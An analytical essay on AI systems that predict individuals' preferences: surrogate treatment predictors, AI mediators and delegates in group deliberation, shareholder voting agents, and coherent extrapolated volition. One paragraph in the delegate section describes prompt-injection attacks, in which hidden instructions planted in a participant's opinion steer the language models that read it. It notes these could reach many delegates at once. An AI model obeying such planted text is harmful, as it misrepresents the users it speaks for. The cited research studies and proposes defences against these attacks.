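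A familiar feature may even count in the opposite direction in a new case. Suppose a developer fits models to people's choices about the worried parent, and finds that people are more willing to tell the parent when the teenager is in greater danger. If the danger comes from the parent, the models would still predict more support for telling, although most of the same people would presumably see the danger as a reason not to tell. Somebody has to notice that the case is different, and in WeBuildAI that is the dispatcher's job. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 17 wanted substantial human oversight of any AI used to allocate kidneys.

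## Predicting the treatment wishes of patients who cannot speak for themselves

Researchers could ask the people in the kidney studies the same question again a week later, but a patient in a coma can't answer at all, and somebody still has to decide about treatment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage from a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

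In the United States, at least 70 per cent of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5 per cent of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. Many Western countries apply three standards in order. Doctors first look for an advance directive, a document in which the patient stated their wishes beforehand. If there isn't one, a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, which is known as the substituted judgement standard. If too little is known about the patient to do that, the surrogate chooses what seems best for the patient.

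*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgement combines the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, if able, with the moral claim that this is what should happen. A better prediction helps only with the factual question, so it will not persuade someone who thinks the family's well-being should also count.

### How well relatives predict

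*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that asked patients what they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, is unlikely to wake, and needs a machine to breathe, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs.

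Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the default next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. But results vary between studies. In those listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, accuracy ranges from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71 per cent. In one of them, a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

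All these figures come from patients who were well enough to answer. Surrogates may do worse in a real emergency, when they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts.

Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance. That seems too harsh if chance means the 50 per cent a coin toss would score, but a coin toss is also too easy a test. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compares surrogates with a crude rule based on American opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuses it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no probabilities, so for those the researchers had the rule predict refusal if the outlook was described negatively and acceptance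 if it was described positively.

The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. (These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates scored above 68 per cent.) Surrogates who had known the patient for decades were no more accurate than a rule that treats everyone alike. Similarly, digital twins often failed to beat the item mean.

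Relatives may still know something about the individual even when accuracy is equal. Suppose 75 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 25 would want it.

| | Correct about the 75 who would refuse | Correct about the 25 who would want it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that predicts refusal for everyone | 75 | 0 | 75% |
| Relatives (invented figures) | 60 | 15 | 75% |

The rule would withhold treatment from all 25 patients who wanted it. The relatives would withhold it from only 10 of them, but would treat 15 patients who did not want treatment. The two scores are identical, but anyone who thinks wrongly letting a patient die is worse than wrongly treating one should prefer the relatives here.

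### From similar patients to one patient's own words

Shalowitz and colleagues expected a rule that took account of patients' characteristics to do better. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would need large surveys of people's demographic details, health, values and relevant experiences, and of the treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate the probability that a particular patient would want a treatment. For S, the answers might show that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

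The prediction would be wrong if S was unlike most such women. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a *personalised* patient preference predictor, a language model trained further on material by or about one person. It would predict which treatment the patient wanted, how they wanted others to decide, and how certain they were. Trained on S's own writing, it might predict that she would want the feeding to continue. The model could use several kinds of data, each with its own weakness.

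| Data about the patient | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Emails, social media posts, health records and recorded conversations with doctors | Much of it has nothing to do with treatment, and people often present an edited version of themselves online |
| Answers to questions about hypothetical treatments | The patient has to supply them in advance, and most people do not even complete an advance directive |
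| Choices in a series of trade-offs, perhaps presented as a game | The same, and hypothetical choices may differ from real ones |
| Answers from relatives after the patient loses capacity | Relatives are often wrong about what the patient wants |

Developers could give medical material more influence by training the model on it more often. They could also start from a model trained on population surveys, so that its predictions would draw on the survey data when there was little personal data.

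Earp and colleagues expect the personalised version to cover more situations than the survey-based one, because it could infer the values behind a person's choices. This is the least certain part of the proposal, because digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers still captured little of what was distinctive about that person's reactions to new questions.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Georg Starke and colleagues built the first working predictor based on machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants, rather than a language model, to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic details, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third also used richer information about personal preferences.

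All three models predicted participants' wishes more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best was 70.6 per cent accurate. Comparing the models with these partners is more informative than comparing them with the 68 per cent figure from older studies, because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers to the same question. As with digital twins, the comparison does not show how much the models learned about individuals, because predicting the most common answer for everybody might have been nearly as accurate.

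In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between two cancer treatments. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost to the patient. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5 per cent of another 20. In an experiment that varied the number of examples, its accuracy rose from 53 per cent with 5 to 64 per cent with 10, then levelled off.

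However, the 50 patients in this study were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, which describes a follow-up on kidney transplants, notes that accuracy of about 70 per cent came from data in which patients' preferences were similar. It was still unclear whether a language model could predict choices when preferences differed.

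Neither study tested the personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues have in mind. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that they are still working on a prototype. They are encouraged by the 85 per cent accuracy that Park and colleagues reported for digital twins, and suggest that similar accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85 per cent is a normalised accuracy, so it is not comparable with the surrogates' raw 68 per cent, and most of the questions used to measure it were not about medical treatment.

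### Checking a prediction that nobody can confirm

If doctors withhold treatment and S dies, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right. If she recovers, doctors can ask her, but the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues accept that every method, human or artificial, has this problem. They propose comparing all the methods on how well they predict the answers that people who still have capacity give to hypothetical scenarios. Researchers could also follow people who are close to losing capacity, predict their wishes from older data, and ask them shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover.

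Checking predictions only against survivors would miss the worst errors. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* reports on a project using patient data from Harborview, an American hospital. The project's researcher can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 10 patients would refuse treatment, and all 10 die because doctors follow the predictions. The test would detect none of these errors because the patients can't contradict the predictions. It would detect some unwanted treatment, since some patients treated against their wishes would survive and could say so.

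Developers also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. A team that tried to build a tool for resuscitation decisions explains on a BMJ blog that hospital records show the resuscitation instruction a patient had, which may not be the one the patient would have wanted. A model trained on these records could learn to reproduce what doctors usually decide.

The philosopher Schwan asked whether the personalised predictor should predict what the patient would actually choose or what would best fit the patient's values. Earp and colleagues favour the second. They don't think doctors should withhold an intravenous drug from an unconscious patient who would refuse it only because of a morbid fear of needles. This view weakens the proposed test, because a model that overrode the fear would be marked wrong when compared with the patient's stated choice. Somebody would have to decide which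 of a person's wishes reflect their values, and that can't be determined from an accuracy score.

### Does a correct guess respect the patient?

The oldest objection to the survey-based predictor is that it uses the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose 90 per cent of people like a patient, S, would refuse tube feeding. Critics such as John and Sharadin argue that acting on this fact does not respect S's autonomy, even if she would refuse it too, because the fact is about other people. On the strictest version of this view, a decision for S should rest only on reasons and evidence that she would have taken into account.

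One reply is that respecting S means giving her the treatment she would have chosen, however we find out what that is. Physicians may disagree about the tool because they understand autonomy differently, according to *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists. A more accurate prediction serves autonomy if autonomy means that treatment fits the patient's preferences. If it means that patients weigh the options and decide for themselves, neither a prediction nor a relative's guess serves it. The comparison with relatives seems right to me only as a reply to people who would leave the decision to relatives on grounds of autonomy.

 

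Predictions based on group statistics can also be badly wrong for particular patients. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse all blood transfusions, and a model without data on religion would predict that they accept them. Even an accurate prediction may reflect an injustice. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, cite evidence that African Americans tend to prefer aggressive care at the end of life partly because they do not trust medical staff to do everything possible for them. A predictor would reproduce that preference without showing the reasons for it. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) argues that equal error rates between groups are therefore not enough, and that a fair system has to represent the patient's own values and worldview.

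#### Whether the patient's reasons matter

The personalised predictor answers part of the objection, because its evidence comes from the patient. Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, objected that a language model still could not understand the reasoning behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues replied that we do not demand such understanding from relatives. If a man's daughter remembered that he did not want to be kept alive in a coma, doctors would respect his wish even if she did not know why. Many patients cannot explain their own preferences either.

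They add that a language model could point to evidence. In their example, it cites an email in which John wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. Relatives and doctors could then judge how much weight the email deserves. But once they have the email, they hardly need the prediction, and the model has mainly helped by searching John's correspondence. Where no such email exists, the model has to extrapolate from text about other things, and any reason it offers is harder to check.

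### Who decides, and who is responsible

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one said they would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate about patients' wishes. Some thought it would give them a starting point or make them feel less alone. Five worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care, and one worried that it might be biased against minorities.

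Of the 26 people interviewed, 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the predictor. Earlier studies had found that most patients also support such a tool if it improves accuracy, but that patients generally want the decision to follow their own preferences, even if this causes their families more stress. Earp and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want. So a patient might want the predictor used while the surrogate refuses to look at it. Although the interviews were few and concerned a hypothetical tool, they revealed a real conflict that better predictions would not resolve.

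Deciding for a patient can be distressing, which gives relatives their own reason to want help. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* summarises a review of 40 studies in which at least a third of surrogates suffered stress, guilt or doubt. Knowing what the patient wanted was the most common source of relief, and 9 of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped. A predictor could therefore comfort relatives who have no idea what to do, but it could also distress those who are confident, since they are often wrong about what the patient wants.

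Howard and colleagues suggest using the prediction as a "soft default", which doctors would follow unless the surrogate objected. This would spare uncertain relatives some of the burden and let the others overrule the tool. Critics fear that relatives would find it hard to overrule. A percentage looks like an answer, and a wife who disagrees with it may feel that she has to prove her case to the doctors. Language models also tend to sound confident even when the evidence is weak.

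Earp and colleagues (2026) respond that relatives and doctors should remain responsible for the decision, that families could decline to use the tool, and that surrogates already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors. A conflicting prediction might even help reveal that a relative is thinking about money or their own grief. These replies establish who would be formally responsible, but not whether relatives would feel free to disagree. Researchers could find that out only by observing families using the tool. Others, including Hubbard and Greenblum, would let a predictor replace the family if it proved more accurate and less biased.

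### Permission given in advance

The case for prediction is unusually strong here because the alternative is another fallible guess. A developer can ask Ana what she thinks about the worried parent, so even a good prediction has to be judged against her own answer. Since S can't be asked, a predictor only has to improve on the guess her husband, parents and doctors would make together. For patients with no relatives, it might provide the only information about their wishes.

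Patients can also authorise a predictor while they still have capacity, so that its use rests on their actual consent rather than presumed consent. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that an advance directive could let people choose between a surrogate and a statistical prediction. Earp and colleagues would let patients specify which data the model may use, such as health records but not old social media posts, and how much weight its prediction should have compared with relatives' views. Advance authorisation also answers Mainz's objection that people care how others work out their preferences, because anyone who dislikes having an algorithm infer their wishes can refuse it.

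Such permission resembles appointing a relative as a proxy, since in both cases a person accepts a way of deciding without knowing what the decision will be. It would not make the prediction correct, and it would not help most patients at first, because people who do not complete advance directives probably would not authorise a predictor either. Earp and colleagues (2024) list several options for these patients: asking relatives for consent, using only public information, going ahead without consent, or not using the tool. They do not choose between these options, saying only that hospitals should initially follow existing law and ethical standards.

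Mertes argues that it would be simpler to help people write advance directives. Earp and colleagues (2026) answer that decades of efforts to do so have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning made treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Ballantyne and Style propose combining the two approaches by having a personalised predictor draft a directive while the person is still well, for the person to correct and approve. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train a prototype AI agent to act as their proxy at a similar stage of planning, and studied how much independence the agent should have and how much control people should keep.

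Once someone has read a draft, corrected it and signed it, the wishes in it are no longer imputed, and the model has only helped to prepare the consultation. How much the signature means would depend on how carefully the person read the draft, and people tend to keep the options a form has preselected, as participants did in Peng and colleagues' experiment. A doctor could go through the draft with the patient and ask about the most serious choices before showing the model's predictions.

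## AI delegates that take part in group decisions for their users

People miss many decisions that affect them for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a tenants' committee that considers a rent increase while an affected tenant is absent. An AI delegate could speak, rank the options or vote on that tenant's behalf.

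AI delegates and AI mediators may both predict what a particular person thinks. A mediator helps people who are present reach agreement, and they read the result and can reject it. A delegate's prediction may be all that its user contributes to the decision. But the user, unlike the members of a simulated public, is a real person who could check what the delegate said.

### A mediator that predicts rankings

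The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words on average.

One language model then drafts many possible group statements. A second one, a personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system runs an election on these predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time and chooses the one that beats all the others, if there is one. Under this method, near-identical drafts do not split the vote. The participants then rank a set of statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.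 The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the participants also rank.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues trained one participant in each of 75 groups to write group statements, and offered a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. They also preferred the system's revised statements to its first ones in about two-thirds of cases. Another experiment tested whether people just prefer whatever they read last, by having the system ignore the criticisms when writing some of the revisions. Participants ranked the revisions that used their criticisms above those that didn't.

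The predicted election seems to have been essential. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. A wrong prediction does limited damage here because it affects which drafts people see but does not count as anyone's vote. It can still eliminate a good draft before anyone has a chance to vote for it. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences*, a study of an earlier version of the system, Bakker et al. (2022) secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members were more likely to dissent from the result, which they could do only because they were there to read it.

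### Choosing several statements to represent a group

A single statement may satisfy nobody on a subject like abortion. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead chose five statements to represent the views of 100 Americans, each standing for 20 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted how well a statement would capture each participant's view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

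The method looks for a statement and a group of 20 people such that the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies what they call balanced justified representation. If every member of some group of 20 would rate a particular statement 4 or higher, at least one of them must end up with a statement that they rate 4 or higher. This holds for any statement that anyone could write, not just those the model drafted, but the condition does not guarantee such a statement for the other 19 people.

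The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating exactly and always finds the best possible statement. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) drops both assumptions. It shows that no method can guarantee a shortfall below 2*β* + *δ* if predictions can be wrong by up to *β* points and drafted statements can fall short of the best ones by up to *δ* points. With *β* = 1 and perfect drafting, no method could guarantee anyone in the group of 20 a statement they would rate above 2 ("moderately"), even if all of them would rate another statement 4 ("very well").

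Fish and colleagues withheld some ratings from GPT-4o, and its predictions of them were off by 0.93 points on average, so some errors were almost certainly larger than 1. But the method depends only on the order of the ratings, and GPT-4o correctly ordered 86.7 per cent of pairs with different ratings. For pairs made up of two people's ratings of the same statement, the figure was 83.3 per cent. These results are direct evidence of individual fidelity, and look much better than the digital twins' performance on new studies. GPT-4o probably did better because participants had just discussed abortion at length, and it had their own accounts of their views, plus their ratings of four other statements on the subject and their reasons.

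Fish and colleagues then showed the five statements to another 100 people and matched each person with one. This time people judged the statements themselves, and 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

### What makes a good delegate

The obvious test of a delegate is whether it says what its user would have said. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that this asks both too much and too little. It asks too much because differences in wording may not matter to the decision. It asks too little because a small difference in one round of discussion can change what happens in the next. They propose that a delegate should lead to an equivalent collective outcome:

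E[*g*ᵢ(*ω*) if the users take part] = E[*g*ᵢ(*ω*) if delegates replace some or all of them]

Here *ω* is the group's decision, *g*ᵢ(*ω*) is how much participant *i* benefits from it, and E is the average over anything random in the process. The equation should hold for every participant and every decision procedure under consideration. Jarrett and colleagues measure how far delegates fall short as the largest gap between the two sides under any of these procedures.

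By this standard, a delegate can be wrong about its user and still represent them well. Suppose five parents vote on whether their school's AI assistant should tell a pupil's parents when the pupil asks about contraception.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | David | Emma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents' own votes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Rejected, 4–1 |
| Ana's delegate is wrong | **Yes** | Yes | No | No | No | Rejected, 3–2 |
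| Ana's and Chloe's delegates are wrong | **Yes** | Yes | **Yes** | No | No | Adopted, 3–2 |

In the second row, Ana's delegate votes for a rule that she opposes, but the school makes the same decision. Ana might still object to having her name recorded in favour of the rule.

A delegate judged only by whether it changes the group's decision can pass more easily in a larger group. In a group of 101 where the other 100 members are each equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the result only if the others tie, which happens 8 per cent of the time. A delegate that always voted against its user's wishes would therefore leave the outcome unchanged 92 per cent of the time. That figure rises to 99 per cent if each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes.

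An error that many delegates share is much more dangerous than an error by one delegate. Suppose 540 of 1,000 users support a rule, but their delegates record one in ten of them as opponents. Support falls to 486 and the rule fails, and correcting any one delegate would not change the result. A developer therefore has to test what happens when delegates replace everyone, as well as when one delegate replaces one person.

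Jarrett and colleagues used data from 2,290 participants in the Habermas Machine research to train and test language models that wrote one part of each participant's contribution, the criticism of the first group statement. They tested the models on people and questions left out of the training. When the trained delegates replaced one or all of a group's members, the estimated benefit to the people they replaced fell little or not at all. Untrained delegates did significantly worse.

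The mediator made the test easier because it tended to ignore unusual criticisms. A separate language model compared the final statements with those based on people's real criticisms. The weakest delegates scored 13 per cent below the best achievable result when they replaced one person and 30 per cent below it when they replaced everyone.

The delegates' task was also easier because each participant had already written an opinion. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but repeated an earlier warning that the rich would leave if it was too severe. The larger trained model made the same point, while the smaller one only agreed with the group statement. Another model estimated the benefits, so the study does not show whether the participants would have accepted the outcomes. Jarrett and colleagues intend such delegates for simulating decision procedures before people use them,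 and do not recommend replacing people with delegates in real decisions.

### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where delegates take part in deliberations for absent users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) described its first results in *HABERMOLT* in May, when the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

A delegate first interviews its user in a chat and records what it learns in a written memory. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user. It writes an opinion from the memory, ranks the statements other delegates have proposed, and may propose one of its own. The platform then uses the Schulze method to select the winning statement. The user can edit the memory, opinion, ranking and proposed statements at any time, and the platform recalculates the result.

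The platform, rather than the user or the delegate, sets some of the rankings. When a new statement arrives, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the user's delegate next reviews the deliberation.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, because they had no independent record of what users thought about each question and so could not measure the delegates' accuracy directly. On their scale, 1 means practically identical in content. Average similarity was 0.745 for the 766 opinions that delegates produced from memory alone and 0.649 for the 33 that followed an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

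This suggests that the language model fills gaps in its knowledge of the user with its own usual answer. The evidence is limited because there were only 33 opinions, and users who request an interview may hold stronger or more unusual views on that topic. Still, delegates with longer memories produced opinions that were slightly more similar to the others. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably with a wider range of language models, were just as alike (0.747).

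Habermolt instructs its delegates to say when the memory gives no clear position. Language models do not do this reliably. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models incomplete lists of preferences and asked questions that the lists sometimes could not answer. The models did much worse on the unanswerable questions, often because they made unstated assumptions. For instance, when comparing two sets of items, they typically preferred the set with the single best item, even if the other set was far larger. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped with some tasks, but led one model to choose it even when the lists could answer the question. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer versions have since overtaken.

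#### How often users corrected their delegates

Users can correct such mistakes only if they notice them. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted by Habermolt, only 8 had revised one, and 82 per cent of opinions had never been revised by anyone. The platform sends each user a weekly email about the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. A user's silence is weak evidence of consent, because the user may have read the opinion and agreed with it or may never have opened the email.

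Low and colleagues found only 12 exchanges in which users told their delegates what was wrong, 9 of which ended with the user saving a new version. Some users softened overly strong claims, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added a consideration that the delegate had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The platform's instructions may have caused some of these problems. They require the delegate to state a clear position in its first sentence and forbid phrases such as "however", which makes it hard to represent someone with mixed feelings.

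When a user corrects an opinion, the delegate usually updates its memory, so later opinions should improve. But opinions it has already given in similar deliberations stay the same unless the user finds and changes each one, so a misunderstanding takes more work to undo when the delegate has done more for its user. The platform also cannot distinguish edits that correct the delegate from edits made because the user had a change of mind.

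The deliberations produced rather vague statements. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. Both judges rated Habermolt's method as the most representative of the delegates' opinions. But they gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale for how easily a policymaker could act on the statement. A statement written by one model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Because the judges relied on the delegates' memories and opinions, a statement could score well for representing views that the users did not hold.

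### Voting on policies and company shares

Some proposed delegates would vote on existing options without joining a discussion. In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which software agents would let citizens take part in many more decisions than they have time to study. Few voters like every policy an elected politician offers, but a personal agent could vote on each policy separately.

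Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election to test whether language models could predict volunteers' choices between policy proposals. The volunteers had chosen between random pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on some of the choices and had them predict others. The models tended to be more accurate than a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always choose Bolsonaro's.

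This shows that the models learned something beyond party loyalty, but what they learned may not have been about individuals. Some proposals are popular with voters of both parties, and a model could beat the bundle rule by learning only which proposals these are. Adding the models' predictions to the answers of a random sample also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample's answers alone.

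In an earlier test on Polis, the platform that Anthropic used for its public constitution, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a participant's past votes and had it predict the next one. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* reports that the model's probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave a 90 per cent chance of agreement, people agreed about 90 per cent of the time. But predicting each statement's average level of agreement for everybody would also be perfectly calibrated, so this result also doesn't show that the model can tell participants apart. The paper sees a use for predictions in large discussions, where more than 90 per cent of possible votes may be missing, but rejects replacing participants with predictions, on ethical and performance grounds.

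Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), extends the approach to political parties. It describes agents based on the legislative records of individual Swiss lawmakers. Agents from the same party deliberate, and Gudiño-Rosero examines whether their joint statements cover more of the views within the party than the party's official communications do.

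#### Investors who do not vote

Many people own shares through a mutual fund, whose managers vote at company meetings without knowing much about what the investors want. Some funds now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2 per cent of those eligible joined a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI delegate. They have not yet tested the idea. The fund would estimate support for a proposal as:

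support = Σ *v*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is investor *i*'s share of the fund's money and *P*ᵢ is the predicted probability that the investor would vote yes. Suppose Ana owns 20 per cent of a fund and Ben and Chloe own 40 per cent each. If their probabilities are 90, 60 and 60 per cent, estimated support is 66 per cent. Fulay and colleagues would also allow the fund to round each prediction to a yes or no first, which would raise estimated support here to 100 per cent.

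As with patients who cannot speak, a delegate would usually only have to improve on somebody else's judgement. Unlike those patients, investors can be asked, but most declined even to pick a voting policy, so they might not take the time to instruct a delegate either. Fulay and colleagues also worry that delegates would represent some groups less accurately than others, and that investors would lose interest in decisions they no longer had to make.

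One suggestion is that a delegate could eventually vote as its user would if the user had studied the proposal at length. The delegate could then vote against what the user currently wants, and the user could not easily tell whether that vote was wiser or a mistake.

### What users choose to tell their delegates

Users may also decide how much to tell a delegate according to what they expect others to do. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this with a mathematical model of two people whose delegates make a joint decision. A delegate starts with an assumption *μ* about what people in general want. If its user's real preference is *θ*, the preference that it expresses is, on average:

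*λθ* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*

The weight *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the user reveals more, but revealing more takes effort. The decision is the average of what the two delegates express. Each user wants to minimize their effort plus the squared distance between the decision and their own preference.

Suppose Ana and Ben must decide, on a scale from 0 to 10, how readily an assistant should tell parents about a teenager's questions. Ana wants 2 and Ben wants 8, but their delegates start by assuming that each wants 5. If Ana reveals enough to move her delegate halfway to her real preference (*λ* = 0.5) and Ben reveals nothing, the delegates express 3.5 and 5, and the decision is the average, 4.25. Ben then has a reason to reveal more, and if he also reaches a *λ* of 0.5, the decision returns to 5. Chen and colleagues find that people on opposite sides of the delegates' starting assumption compete in this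 way and reveal more.

If both people wanted 2, each could save effort by leaving the explaining to the other. The model assumes that revealing everything takes infinite effort, so neither would ever do it, and the decision would stay above 2 even though they agreed on 2. When people share an unusual view, their delegates could therefore understate it.

In this model, users can withhold information but cannot lie. If they could lie, averaging would also reward exaggeration. If both delegates fully believed their users, honest answers of 2 and 8 would give a decision of 5, but Ana could lower it to 4 by claiming to want 0. Tessler, Evans and colleagues give this as a reason for the Habermas Machine to combine rankings rather than strengths of preference. Ana can rank an option last, but saying how much she hates it has no further effect. She may still gain by ranking the options dishonestly.

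A participant could also attack the system by writing an opinion with hidden instructions for the language model that reads it. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks using data from a British deliberation experiment and found that their success depended on how opinions were divided and on the rhetoric the attacker used. The thesis proposes detecting the attacks and training models to resist them. In Habermolt, delegates can read all the opinions in a deliberation before they propose a statement, so one planted instruction could reach many users' delegates.

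## Simulated public deliberation as a source of AI values

A simulated public is a group of language-model agents that discuss a question as a cross-section of society might. A developer can ask them any number of questions, including what people would think after hearing the arguments, which an ordinary survey does not measure. Unlike a delegate, which its user can correct, a simulated member may not correspond to any real person who could correct it. Two proposals for deciding the values of AI systems depend on predicting what people would think after hearing the arguments. The first concerns AI far more advanced than today's, and the second describes a system that a small team could build.

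### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any person, should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that the resulting wishes agree. The proposal, usually shortened to CEV, relies on a distinction between a person's decision and their volition. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, handing him box A follows his decision but not his volition.

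Knowing more would lead Fred to ask for box B, and thinking for longer might show him an easier way to get what he wants. The condition about the people we wish we were covers desires a person would disown. Fred plans to kill Steve and says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The last condition is there because people form their views partly by talking to one another, so the AI would have to predict conversations as well as individual minds.

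Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how much to trust such a prediction. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted view to the person now. It is short if Ana would change her mind about the worried parent after learning a single fact, and much longer if she would need years of education first. Spread is how unpredictable her eventual view is, and muddle is how much her wishes contradict one another. When there is too much of either, the system should leave the question open, ask its programmers or shut down rather than guess.

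The system would weigh how strong and clear people's wishes are, rather than simply follow the majority. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60 per cent, and the system would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Yudkowsky already had doubts about these rules when the essay came out. The system would first have to work out which procedure people want, which might not be CEV, and rules that demanded compromise could make it too hard to switch to another one.

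*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the reference site Arbital, describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. It suggests that people could agree in advance to use CEV for a later system, after a more limited one had dealt with the immediate dangers. People who disagree about what the AI should do might still accept the same method of deciding, just as two scientists with different estimates of the electron's mass can both accept the result of an experiment. Where people's extrapolated wishes differ, as they might about pizza toppings, the AI should leave the matter alone.

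Coherent extrapolated volition, as Yudkowsky imagined it, would require modelling each person's mind in enough detail to estimate what they would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years. He expected predictions about humanity as a whole to be more reliable than predictions about any one person. For example, the AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposition. But if the model were wrong about how learning changes people in general, averaging across people would not remove the error.

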